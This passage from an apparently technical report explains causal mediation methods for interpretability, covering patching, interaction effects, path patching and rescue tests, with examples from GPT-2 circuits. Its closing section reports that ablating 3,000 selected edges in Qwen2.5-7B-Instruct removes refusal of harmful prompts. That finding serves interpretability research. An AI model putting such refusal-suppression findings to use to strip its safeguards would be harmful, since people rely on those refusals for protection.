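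The test of the link from carriers to gates used the activation of the highest-ranked gate, a feature in layer 45. With an injection, this activation was between about 1,700 and 2,300 for the six concepts tested. Ablating all the carriers raised it to between about 3,800 and 5,950, and even ablating only the top 5% raised it substantially. The activation rose for concepts the model nearly always detected, such as trees (97%), and for one it never detected, monuments. Ablating features with weak attribution to the gate left its activation close to the baseline. Two other gates gave similar results.

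The way the researchers selected carriers largely determined the direction of this result. They chose carriers partly because their weights opposed the gates, so removing them should raise a gate, just as a test of a direct edge is nearly bound to confirm it. The size of the rise and its consistency across concepts are more informative. The controls show that changing arbitrary earlier features doesn't raise the gate, but the researchers chose the control features for their weak attribution, so a small effect was also expected. A stricter control would use features that respond to the injection as strongly as the carriers do but have no weights that oppose the gate.

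The researchers also measured the carriers' effect on the model's answers. Ablating about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying their values into trials without an injection raised detection only to about 10.5%. The table shows which links these experiments tested.

| Link | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers to a gate | ablate all carriers, read one gate | about 1,700–2,300 rises to 3,800–5,950 |
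| Gates to detection | ablate 200 gates | 39.5% falls to 10.1% |
| Gates to detection | copy suppressed gate values into trials without an injection | at most 25.1% |
| Carriers to detection | ablate about 441,000 carriers | 38.6% falls to 13.8% |
| Carriers to detection | copy carrier values into trials without an injection | about 10.5% |
| Carriers to detection through gates | none | no direct test |

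The experiments therefore support three links separately: carriers affect gates, gates affect detection, and carriers affect detection. They don't establish that the carriers affect detection through the gates. Ablating either group leaves detection at a similarly low level, but two interventions can have equally large effects by different routes. None of these experiments ablated the carriers while holding the gates at their suppressed values, which would show how much the carriers matter when the gates can't change.

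The tests also don't match exactly, because the researchers measured the carriers' effect on one gate at a time but tested the gates' effect on detection with up to 200 gates together. The highest-ranked gate's activation has a correlation of only −0.228 with detection, so by itself it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Copying the carriers' values also produced less than half as much detection as copying the gates' values. Perhaps the carriers can't fully suppress the gates without other effects of the injection. Measuring the gates while copying the carriers' values would help settle this. The role of attention is also unclear, because no single head was critical but the attention layers together help pass on the signal.

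One analysis in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does combine the links. It calculates how the injection's strength s affects a target L, such as the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No", through an earlier feature A and a later feature B:

edge(A→B) = (1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂B) (∂B/∂A) (∂A/∂s) ds

The three derivatives measure how the target responds to B, how B responds to A and how A responds to the injection. The integral adds up their product as the injection strength increases from zero, and dividing by ΔL, the total change in the target, turns the result into a share. For an injection of "bread", carriers in the middle layers feed the same gate in layer 45, which is the most important gate in the graph. This agrees with the proposed circuit, but it was calculated from gradients, without intervening on either stage. Much of the carriers' effect on detection could still bypass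 the gates, which would be consistent with every number in the table.

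## Mediation: how much of an effect passes through a stage

The results on injected concepts can't be combined to show how much of the carriers' effect on detection passes through the gates, because the experiments changed the gates differently. One experiment moved a gate to its value when the carriers are ablated, while another moved the gates to their values without an injection. The second experiment's result predicts the effect of the first change only if detection responds the same way to both changes.

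To test whether A acts through B, we leave A intact and set B to the activation it has when A is removed. If A changes one part of B's activation and the output depends only on a different part, the output stays the same.

In the original toy model, setting b to 0 while a stays at 1 lowers the output from 4.5 to 1.5, so 3 of the 3.5 lost by removing a passes through b. In the modified version, where b copies x, removing a doesn't change b, so the loss through b is 0.

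### Total, direct and indirect effects

The standard definitions come from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), whose notation is slightly simplified here. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the cause is x and the mediator is m, and let M(x) be the value the mediator naturally takes when the cause is x. If x is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, the total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

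To measure a direct effect, we change the cause and stop the mediator from responding. The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value m in both runs:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

With the prompt x as the cause and b as the mediator, this is 1.5 + b in the toy model. The direct effect therefore depends on the value at which b is held: it is 1.5 when b is 0 and 2.5 when b is 1.

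Pearl's natural direct effect holds the mediator at the value it would have had without the cause. In the earlier example, a drug gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without treatment this patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. The controlled direct effect, with aspirin fixed at a normal dose, is not zero. A doctor who plans to prescribe aspirin to everyone needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches needs the natural one.

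An indirect effect has no controlled version, since holding variables constant can't block a direct link from the cause to the output. Pearl instead leaves the cause at its reference value and changes only the mediator, setting it to the value it would have had if the cause had been present. For the patient, this means withholding the drug and giving as much aspirin as the patient would have taken while on the drug.

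The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out in 1992 that measuring natural effects in people would require testing the same patients both with and without treatment. Much of Pearl's paper concerns assumptions that make an estimate possible without doing this. With a network, a researcher can store M(1) and M(0) and insert either value into either run.

Pearl's direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. In the toy model they are 1.5 and 2, and the total is 4.5. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an extreme case, taken from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

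Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the indirect effect of switching the cause on (from 0 to 1) minus the direct effect of switching it off (from 1 to 0). In the toy model, the indirect effect is 2. Switching x off while b stays at 1 lowers the output from 4.5 to 2, a direct effect of −2.5, so the total effect is 2 − (−2.5) = 4.5. In a linear model, switching the cause off reverses the effect of switching it on, so the direct and indirect effects of switching it on add up to the total.

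### One name for two quantities

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following Robins and Greenland, uses the name "pure indirect effect" for what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. VanderWeele's own "natural indirect effect" is the effect of the same change in the mediator when the cause is present. In the toy model, the pure effect is 2 and VanderWeele's natural effect is 3, so readers need to check which one a paper means by "natural indirect effect". The rest of this report uses the term in VanderWeele's sense and uses "pure" for Pearl's direct and indirect effects.

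| Effect | Definition | Toy model, x through b |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Interaction effect (INT) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) | 4.5 − 2 − 1.5 + 0 = 1 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 |

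The interaction effect is the part of the total effect that appears only when the mediator and its bypass change together. Here it comes from the product bu. In the example of the drug and the proteins, the interaction effect is the whole effect.

VanderWeele also divided the total into four parts, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out the formulas. The division starts from the controlled direct effect at any reference level m*, and adds a reference interaction that corrects for the difference between m* and M(0):

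TE = CDE(m*) + reference interaction + INT + PIE

Suppose a researcher holds b at its mean of 0.5 in both runs of the toy model. The controlled direct effect is then 2, the reference interaction is −0.5, and the four parts sum to 2 − 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 4.5. Mean-ablating the mediator therefore gives a direct effect of 2, which differs from the pure direct effect of 1.5. If m* equals M(0), the reference interaction is zero and only three parts remain.

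Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the interaction part can carry clinical information, though statisticians often regard it as a nuisance. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* describes an example in which smoking widens small veins called venules and also raises the risk of stroke. Here the interaction part is the risk from widened venules that exists only because the person also smokes.

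### From medicine to transformers

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, treating the prompt as the cause and a neuron or attention head as the mediator. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues ran the experiment on factual recall that Zhang and Nanda later repeated. Their method, causal tracing, restores clean activations to a corrupted run one place at a time, so each restoration measures a pure indirect effect.

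Researchers soon began to use such measurements to infer series of stages. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J pairs of arithmetic questions with different numbers. They copied the output of one MLP or attention layer from one question into the other and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers shifted. Apart from the first MLP at the positions of the numbers, the largest effects were at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and in MLPs around layer 20.

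Stolfo and colleagues then used pairs of prompts with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The late MLPs' share of the effect of all MLPs fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. They concluded that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question and that the MLPs there compute the result. The second experiment is good evidence about what each group of components represents. But each effect runs from the prompt through one component to the output, so the experiments don't show how much of attention's effect passes through the late MLPs.

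We can't find how much of the effect passes through a stage by adding up the individual effects either. In the toy model, noising a, b and u one at a time has effects of 3.5, 3 and 2. These sum to 8.5, but the total effect is 4.5, because a and b lie on the same route and b and u are factors in the same product. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* makes a related point about studies of people, where the effects along separate paths need not sum to the total effect, so a path's percentage of their sum can differ from its percentage of the total.

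Path patching measures a route directly. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the IOI circuit, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented it as a general method in 2023. To measure the effect of A through B, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the clean prompt with A's output corrupted and record the activation that B then has. To test only the direct link from A to B, hold the other components between them at their clean values.
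2. Run the clean prompt again with A intact, and give B the recorded activation.

The change in the output in step 2 is the effect of A through B. Pearl had already defined such path-specific effects in 2001. His definition replaces selected inputs to the variables rather than the variables themselves, so one component can receive the clean value of A while another receives the corrupted value. In the toy model, passing the corrupted a only to b lowers the output by 3, and passing it only to y lowers the output by 0.5. These reductions add up to 3.5, the full effect of removing a.

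Being able to give different components different values of A solves a problem that blocks similar measurements in medicine. To isolate the path from x through a and b to y in the toy model, a researcher must send a = 1 to b and a = 0 to y. The variable a is a recanting witness, meaning that it lies both on the path of interest and on a route around the mediator. Chen Avin and colleagues described such variables in 2005. In a patient's body, a has only one value at a time, so ordinary experiments can't recover the effect of the path, but a researcher with access to a network's activations can supply both values.

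### What noising and denoising measure

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains in these terms what activation patching measures. The analysis starts from the residual stream, which always provides a path around each component. Just after an attention head adds its output h, the stream is r + h, where r contains everything from earlier layers and from the other heads in the same layer. Patching the head changes h but not r. For an MLP, r is the stream the MLP takes as input.

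Write Φ(r, h) for the model's final output, with r and h for clean values and r′ and h′ for corrupted ones. Denoising puts h into the corrupted run, and noising puts h′ into the clean run:

denoising effect = Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r′, h′) = PIE

noising effect = Φ(r, h) − Φ(r, h′) = NIE

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves Φ(r, h) − Φ(r′, h) − Φ(r, h′) + Φ(r′, h′), which is the interaction effect. Noising therefore measures PIE + INT. Adding the pure direct effect, Φ(r, h′) − Φ(r′, h′), to the noising effect cancels Φ(r, h′) and gives the total:

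TE = PIE + PDE + INT

In the toy model, denoising b raises the output by 2 and noising it lowers the output by 3. These effects differ in size by 1, as they did for stage A, where noising lowered the output by 3.5 and denoising raised it by 2.5.

Denoising depends on the state of the bypass as much as noising does, since it holds the bypass at corrupted values while noising holds it at clean ones. The word "pure" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that 2 is b's true contribution and that noising inflates it. Someone who wants to know what b does on the clean prompt has good reason to prefer 3. But it would be a mistake to attribute the 3 to b alone, because it includes a product that is also counted in u's noising effect of 2.

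The share of the effect that passes through B also depends on the choice of cause. For the claim that A acts through B, the cause is a, and changing a leaves u at 1. The product bu then equals b, so the interaction effect is 0 and both versions of the indirect effect are 3, which is 86% of A's total effect of 3.5. When the cause is the prompt x instead, the share through B is 44% by denoising and 67% by noising. A statement such as "two thirds of the effect passes through this stage" is therefore incomplete without the cause and the run that supplied the rest of the model.

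### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in its bypass. Then

INT = δ_M · H · δ_B

where H is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the output as a function of the stream, over the region between the four runs. It follows that |INT| is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in that region. The interaction vanishes if the prompts don't differ in the component or in its bypass, or if their effects on the output simply add.

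The same pattern holds in the toy model. The only curvature involving both b and its bypass comes from the product bu. This curvature equals 1, and b and u each change by 1, so INT = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the corrupted prompt lowered u only to 0.5, the interaction would be 0.5.

To see how much the choice between noising and denoising matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their average effect under each method. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean they were identical.

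| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, corrupted by swapping the names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| IOI, corrupted with unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, corrupted with unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than (choosing a later year) | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement is closest where the prompts are most alike, as the formula predicts. In the subject-verb task, the prompts differ in a single word. Prompt similarity may also explain why Vig and colleagues found nearly equal noising and denoising effects for attention heads on one of their datasets, where the corruption replaced "she" with "he".

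However, choosing very similar prompts does not always solve the problem. Swapping the names in an IOI sentence still leaves one name repeated, so the heads that detect repetition still detect it. Noising then ranks none of the four induction heads, which are one group of these heads, in the top 26, but it ranks one of them second when the replacement names are unrelated. Similar prompts therefore reduce the interaction partly by hiding the components that take part in it.

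Interactions can also go unnoticed in tests on artificial models. Tracr compiles small programs into transformers, which researchers use to check whether their methods find a known circuit. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was practically zero for every mediator and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

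### What the interaction reveals about backup heads

The interaction is easier to interpret in the IOI circuit, because earlier work had established what many of its heads do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs, with unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. In the table, L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, and the effects are average changes in the logit difference.

| Head | Known role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
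|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| L10H10 | backup, resembles a Name Mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| L10H2 | backup, copies both names | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| L5H5 | induction, responds to the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by noising. Restoring its clean output greatly improves a corrupted run, but corrupting that output in a clean run does little harm. L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Restoring its clean output to a corrupted run has no effect, because other heads have to turn its signal into an answer, and in that run they are processing a prompt without a repeated name.

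Each direction of patching therefore misses a different part of the circuit. Noising moves the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers from ranks 4 to 12 down to ranks 15 to 128. Denoising ranks eight of the nine heads that detect or locate the repeated name outside the top 26. These rankings are based on average effects, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the denoising effect varies between prompts by more than its mean.

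A head's interaction with the model as a whole doesn't show which components it backs up, or whether it backs up any. A negative interaction means that a head matters less when the rest of the model works, as a backup would. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether this identifies backups by ablating the three Name Movers and measuring each backup head's noising effect again. The effect changed by no more than 0.02 for L10H10 and two of the other heads that resemble Name Movers, so their negative interaction must come from some other part of the model, perhaps the final normalisation or the heads that push against the answer. L10H2 has hardly any interaction, yet its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the Name Movers were ablated. L11H2 also has an interaction close to zero, and it switched from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

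Backups do show up in a comparison like that of Gong and colleagues, who measured how much a head's effect grows once others are gone. With its sign kept, that change is the cross-interaction:

cross-interaction of A and B = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

L10H2 has a positive cross-interaction of 0.26 with the Name Movers. Two early MLPs in GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year also have a positive cross-interaction with each other. Mean-ablating one reduces performance by 0.374 and mean-ablating the other reduces it by 0.517, but ablating both reduces it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 0.891.

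A negative value can mean that A works through B, because removing A then has less effect once B is gone. For a and b in the toy model, the cross-interaction is 3.5 − 3.5 − 3 = −3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative values for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and an earlier head that detects or locates the repeated name, and concluded that the S-Inhibition heads depend on the earlier ones. This agrees with earlier path patching results. But the sign alone would not establish the dependence, since the cross-interaction of b and u is also negative (4 − 3 − 2 = −1) even though neither feeds the other.

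The sign can also be positive when one head does depend on another. Ablating L8H6 halves the harm done by the Negative Name Mover L10H7, so L10H7 relies on L8H6. Their cross-interaction is still positive because what L10H7 passes on is harmful. Finding out whether A acts through B requires setting B to the value it takes when A changes.

### Does a head's effect survive a change upstream?

Researchers describing a circuit often assume that an effect measured in one setting will be the same in another. For example, if patching a Name Mover head changes the logit difference by 0.5, they may assume it would have the same effect after they change an S-Inhibition head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why patching one head at a time can't test this assumption.

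When we patch a alone in the toy model, b recomputes and equals a. When we patch b alone, a stays at 1. If we add 5(a − 1)(b − a) to the output, the new term is zero in all these experiments, because either b = a or a = 1, so the changed model would pass the same tests. But if we set a to 0 and hold b at 1, the changed model outputs −1, while the original outputs 4.

Kadu and colleagues therefore measure four states. Write Y(A, B) for the output with each head's own output either clean or replaced by one from another prompt. The four-point contrast is

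T = Y(replaced, replaced) − Y(replaced, clean) − Y(clean, replaced) + Y(clean, clean)

The first two terms give B's effect after the change to A, and the last two subtract its effect before the change. T is zero if B's effect stays the same. T has the same form as the interaction effect, except that the change is to one head instead of the whole prompt. Ordinary patching of A gives neither of the first two terms, because it lets B recompute.

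They tested 12 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover in GPT-2 small, on three prompts. Of the 36 cases, 31 ran without error and produced enough variation in the output to analyse. In each, they measured the contrast T at 256 combinations of replaced outputs. In the median case, the root mean square of T was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, or 0.007 logits. T could be considerably larger at individual combinations, and its largest value within a case had a median of 17.4%.

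A replication on 24 new prompts, with criteria registered in advance, again found small contrasts. In all eight sentence templates, the typical contrast was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range over which the Name Mover's effect varied. The 1% limit was less strict than it sounds, because that range included exaggerated replacements and was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment. Kadu and colleagues also used four early heads with no known role in IOI as controls, but this comparison failed because most of the control heads' contrasts were too small to separate reliably from rounding error. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so they call the whole result exploratory.

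These small contrasts can be consistent with the interaction of −2.28 for L9H9, one of the Name Movers, because the two experiments change different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed everything that bypasses the head, while Kadu and colleagues changed one S-Inhibition head. Once L9H9's own output is fixed, its effect can depend heavily on the rest of the model without depending much on any single S-Inhibition head.

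The four-point test also doesn't measure mediation, because it fixes that output. S-Inhibition heads are thought to change where the Name Movers attend, and therefore what they copy. The test overrides this route, as Kadu and colleagues acknowledge. In the original toy model, T for a and b is 1 − 4 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 0, even though b depends entirely on a. If the contrast is small, we can add B's measured effect to A's effect with B held fixed, but we can't infer how much of A's effect goes through B.

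### Blocking the late layers

Clamping a set of later components gives at least a rough measure of routing. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) studied factual recall in GPT-2 small by swapping the output of the first MLP at the last token. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's first choice is "Yahoo". Replacing the MLP's output with its output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in" dropped that answer to 95th place.

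The swapped signal could reach the output in two ways. It could stay in the residual stream until the end, or later layers could take it up and transform it. To separate these, Guo and colleagues repeated the swap while holding the outputs of the late attention layers and MLPs at their clean values at that position. This blocks any route that needs a response from the late layers and leaves the residual stream open. If the signal only travelled along the stream, clamping would make no difference. They calculated

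recovered share = 1 − (mean squared error with swap and clamp) / (mean squared error with swap alone)

where the error is the distance from the clean output, measured as a logit difference. Over 500 pairs of prompts, the recovered share was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.86. Late MLPs alone accounted for 0.57 and late attention alone for 0.17, with 0.08 shared between them. Most of the early MLP's effect on the answer therefore depends on how later layers respond, especially the MLPs.

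Because the measure squares the errors, 0.82 makes the direct route look smaller than it is. The remaining squared error is 0.18 of the original, and the square root of 0.18 is 0.42, so with the late layers clamped, the swap still moved the output about 42% as far as before. Similarly, in the toy model, holding b at its clean value when we remove a shrinks the loss from 3.5 to 0.5, a reduction of 86%, but the squared measure gives 98%.

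If we take the clean run as the reference, the effect the clamp removes is also a natural indirect effect rather than a pure one. It includes any interaction between the swapped signal in the stream and the late layers' response to it. The clamp covers whole attention layers and MLPs, so it can't identify the heads or neurons that carry the effect. Guo and colleagues present the result as one about blocks of layers.

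## Rescue tests: restoring a later stage after an earlier one is removed

Guo and colleagues ran a version of biology's rescue experiment when they swapped an early signal and held the late layers at their clean values. If a cell changes after a geneticist disables a gene, the cause may be the loss of that gene or other damage from the editing. Putting an intact copy of the gene back tests this, and *The Rise of CRISPR/Cas for Genome Editing in Stem Cells* calls such a rescue the "gold standard" for linking a trait to a gene. *Non-Coding Negative Regulatory Features in Livestock Genomes* describes a rescue at a later step in the causal chain. If deleting a stretch of DNA makes some gene too active, a researcher can leave the deletion in place, turn that gene back down and see whether the cell recovers.

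A rescue test of two stages in a language model follows the same plan. The researcher ablates stage A, leaves it ablated, returns stage B to its clean value and measures how much performance comes back.

### The inference

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ablating A lowers both B and performance.
2. With A still ablated, the researcher returns B, and nothing else, to its clean value.
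3. Performance returns.
4. Therefore A's contribution to performance ran largely through B.

Premise 1 requires B to fall, because otherwise there is nothing to restore. In the modified toy model, where b copies the input x, b stays at 1 after the ablation, so setting it to 1 changes nothing and the recovery is zero.

In premise 2, the researcher keeps A ablated so that the recovered performance can't come from A by another route. The researcher also restores only what the ablation took from B. If A normally supplies a tenth of B's activation, ablating A lowers B's activation by a tenth and the researcher restores that tenth, so the rest of B's effect isn't attributed to A.

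The inference assumes that B has the same effect in the damaged model as in the intact one. If the components that read B respond fully only when A is present, a restored B will have a smaller effect than normal.

### The recovery fraction

Write Y(clean) for performance in the intact model, Y(ablated) for performance without A, and Y(restored) for performance without A but with B at its clean value. The recovery fraction is the performance regained divided by the performance lost:

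R = ( Y(restored) − Y(ablated) ) / ( Y(clean) − Y(ablated) )

The performance regained equals the original loss minus the loss that remains, so we can also write

R = 1 − ( Y(clean) − Y(restored) ) / ( Y(clean) − Y(ablated) )

which is one minus the share of the loss that remains. In the toy model, the parallel component u stays at 1 throughout:

| Run | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
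| A ablated | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A ablated, B restored | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A intact, B held at its ablated value | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Ablating a costs 3.5, and restoring b brings back 3, so R is 3/3.5, or 86%. The remaining 0.5 is A's direct effect.

R is negative if restoration makes performance worse and above 1 if performance ends up better than in the clean run. It is also unreliable when the ablation does little damage, because its denominator is then close to zero. Suppose the ablation lowers performance by 10 on one prompt, and restoration recovers 9 of that. On another prompt, the ablation lowers performance by 0.1, and restoration lowers it by a further 0.1. The two recoveries are 90% and −100%, which average −5%. Dividing the total gain by the total loss gives 8.9/10.1, or 88%, which describes the two prompts much better.

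### Restoring the part that was removed

Some experiments called rescues put back the ablated component itself. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, explicitly borrow the idea from genetics. They trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one. At a given layer, they set two streams to zero, then restored one of them to its clean value. They measured damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They used the second form of the recovery fraction.

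For streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 recovered 81% on average, and restoring stream 2 recovered 75%. These figures add up to more than 100% because each stream can supply much of what the model loses when both are missing. Recovery was less even for other pairs, such as streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 recovered 67%.

These numbers measure redundancy, not order. Restoring stream 0 leaves only stream 2 at zero, so the test compares the damage from losing one stream with the damage from losing both. Neither stream is an earlier stage that could act through the other.

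Restoring an ablated part can also show where it acts. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) zeroed an attention head in a Qwen model at every token of a maths task. Restoring the head on only the answer's tokens recovered all of the lost performance, while restoring it on only the prompt's tokens recovered 2%. The head therefore acts while the model writes the answer, but the experiment doesn't identify the later stage that receives its output.

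### Holding the later stage down

The reverse experiment is path patching, which holds B at its ablated value while A stays active. In the last row of the toy table, this lowers the output by 3, the same amount that the rescue restored. Although the amounts match, a successful rescue shows that the fall in B was necessary for most of the loss, while a large drop from holding B at its ablated value shows that the fall in B is sufficient to cause most of it.

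The two tests give different results when A and B interact. If we add the product ab to the toy model's output, the clean output is 5.5 and ablating a lowers it by 4.5. Restoring b still recovers only 3 of that loss, or 67%, because the product stays at zero without a. Holding b at 0 while a is active lowers the output by 4, or 89% of the loss from ablating a. Reporting both percentages lets the reader see that A and B interact.

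He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, ran both tests on one mechanism. Their small language model has separate modules that can exchange information only through a shared channel. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. When asked where the football is, the model answers "room". When He and Wu replaced the message between the modules with one from another input, in which Bill has the football, the model answered "hospital".

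The foreign message could change which record the receiving module looks up, or it could affect the module's internal state directly. To find out, He and Wu kept the foreign message and restored only the module's lookup queries to their original values. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original message and inserted the queries the foreign message had induced, which reproduced the foreign message's output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries preserved 93–97% of the foreign message's effect.

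Evidence of this kind is rarely clearer, but He and Wu had built the model so that they could list every route between the modules. They also tried the tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary transformer, using a task in which the model writes a name and later looks up that name's code in a table. Replacing the name's representation changed 72 of 128 answers. Both tests succeeded in 70 of those 72, compared with 2 for random changes of matched size.

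A researcher can also start from a damaged run and repair an earlier stage while keeping a later one damaged. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision model that fills in the hidden parts of radar images and does worse when the images contain a grainy noise known as speckle. Restoring 64 neurons in the first MLP to their noise-free values recovered 44.1% of the lost accuracy, measured as the correlation with the true scene. When they also held the values that three later attention heads carry at their noisy level, 37.4% of that gain disappeared. Holding the 36 neurons that respond most selectively to speckle instead removed only 3.5%. The repair therefore depends far more on what the three heads carry than on the neurons that a search for speckle detectors would have picked out.

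### Supplying a substitute

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies how Gemma 2-2B, a small open model, continues patterns of the form ABA or ABB. The researchers used a signal from other prompts instead of a stage's own clean value. They averaged the output of 29 attention heads over prompts with ten worked examples and added the result, called a function vector, to prompts without examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Random vectors of the same size gave 0.5% accuracy.

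They then repeated this with different heads set to zero. Without seven heads thought to compute the pattern, accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB and fell to 65% on ABA. Without nine heads thought to read the pattern out, it fell to 29% and 13%. The vector can thus replace the first group's output, fully for ABB and partly for ABA, but it has little effect without the second group. Geneticists use a similar combination of two interventions, called epistasis analysis, to order the genes in a pathway. *A systematic genetic screen for genes involved in sensing inorganic phosphate availability* applied it to yeast.

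These results are better evidence for the order of the stages than for how much performance a rescue restores. The model could hardly do the task without examples, so removing the first group of heads could hardly lower its performance, and there is no loss from which to calculate a recovery fraction. The researchers also multiplied the vector by 25. *Efficient CRISPR-rAAV engineering of endogenous genes to study protein function* warns of a similar problem in biology, where cells that produce far more of a protein than normal can give a false-positive rescue. Returning B to exactly its clean value on the same prompt avoids this problem.

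### Why restoring a whole layer must succeed

If a researcher ablates something in layer 5 and then restores the entire residual stream, at every token, after layer 15, the later layers compute the same output as in the clean run, because the residual stream is their only source of information about the prompt. Recovery is 100% whatever the researcher ablated, so the result is a useful check on the code but provides no evidence about how the model works.

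A rescue test provides evidence when a small restoration recovers much of the lost behavior. Near the end of the model, however, even restoring a single token can be almost guaranteed to work. On the odd-number task, Jiang restored the state of Mamba-130M at the token where it gives its answer, with only one layer left to run. This recovered 97.5% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, because nearly all the information needed for the answer had already reached that token.

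The number of restored values can also be a misleading measure of how much of the ablation's change was undone. If an ablation changes a layer's state almost entirely along one direction, restoring that one direction out of thousands nearly restores the whole state. A good report therefore gives both the share of the change that the restoration undid and the share of performance that returned.

A restoration can also come too early to work. Khan, Akhil P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a 28-layer model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description, and reads its score for each option at a marker token. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model's choice often followed the name. Restoring the markers to their states from the original input undid this only from layer 16 onwards. Blocking the markers' attention to the names mattered most in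 layers 14 to 17, so a marker restored before then reads the misplaced names again. The later stage, B, has to be restored after the last layer at which it takes in the damaged signal, or held at its clean value through all the layers at which it reads that signal.

### One coordinate for refusal

The most direct recent rescue test of a stage in a language model comes from Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*. It concerns how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, comes to refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had found that the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction closely tied to refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu calculated this direction, v, at layer 15 and took as stage B the coordinate

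z = v · h

where h is the residual stream at a token. This is a single number per token, while h has 3,584.

Stage A was a set of edges between components before layer 15. The researchers estimated how much each of 260,956 edges contributes to the coordinate and selected the 3,000 with the highest scores. To ablate an edge, they replaced the signal it carries with the signal from a run with the refusal direction removed at every layer. They measured performance as the log-odds that the model starts its reply with a refusal, averaged over 64 harmful prompts not used to choose the direction or the edges.

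| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 4.943 |
| 3,000 selected edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Three random sets of 3,000 edges ablated | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected edges ablated, coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Selected edges ablated, whole layer 15 state restored | 4.943 |

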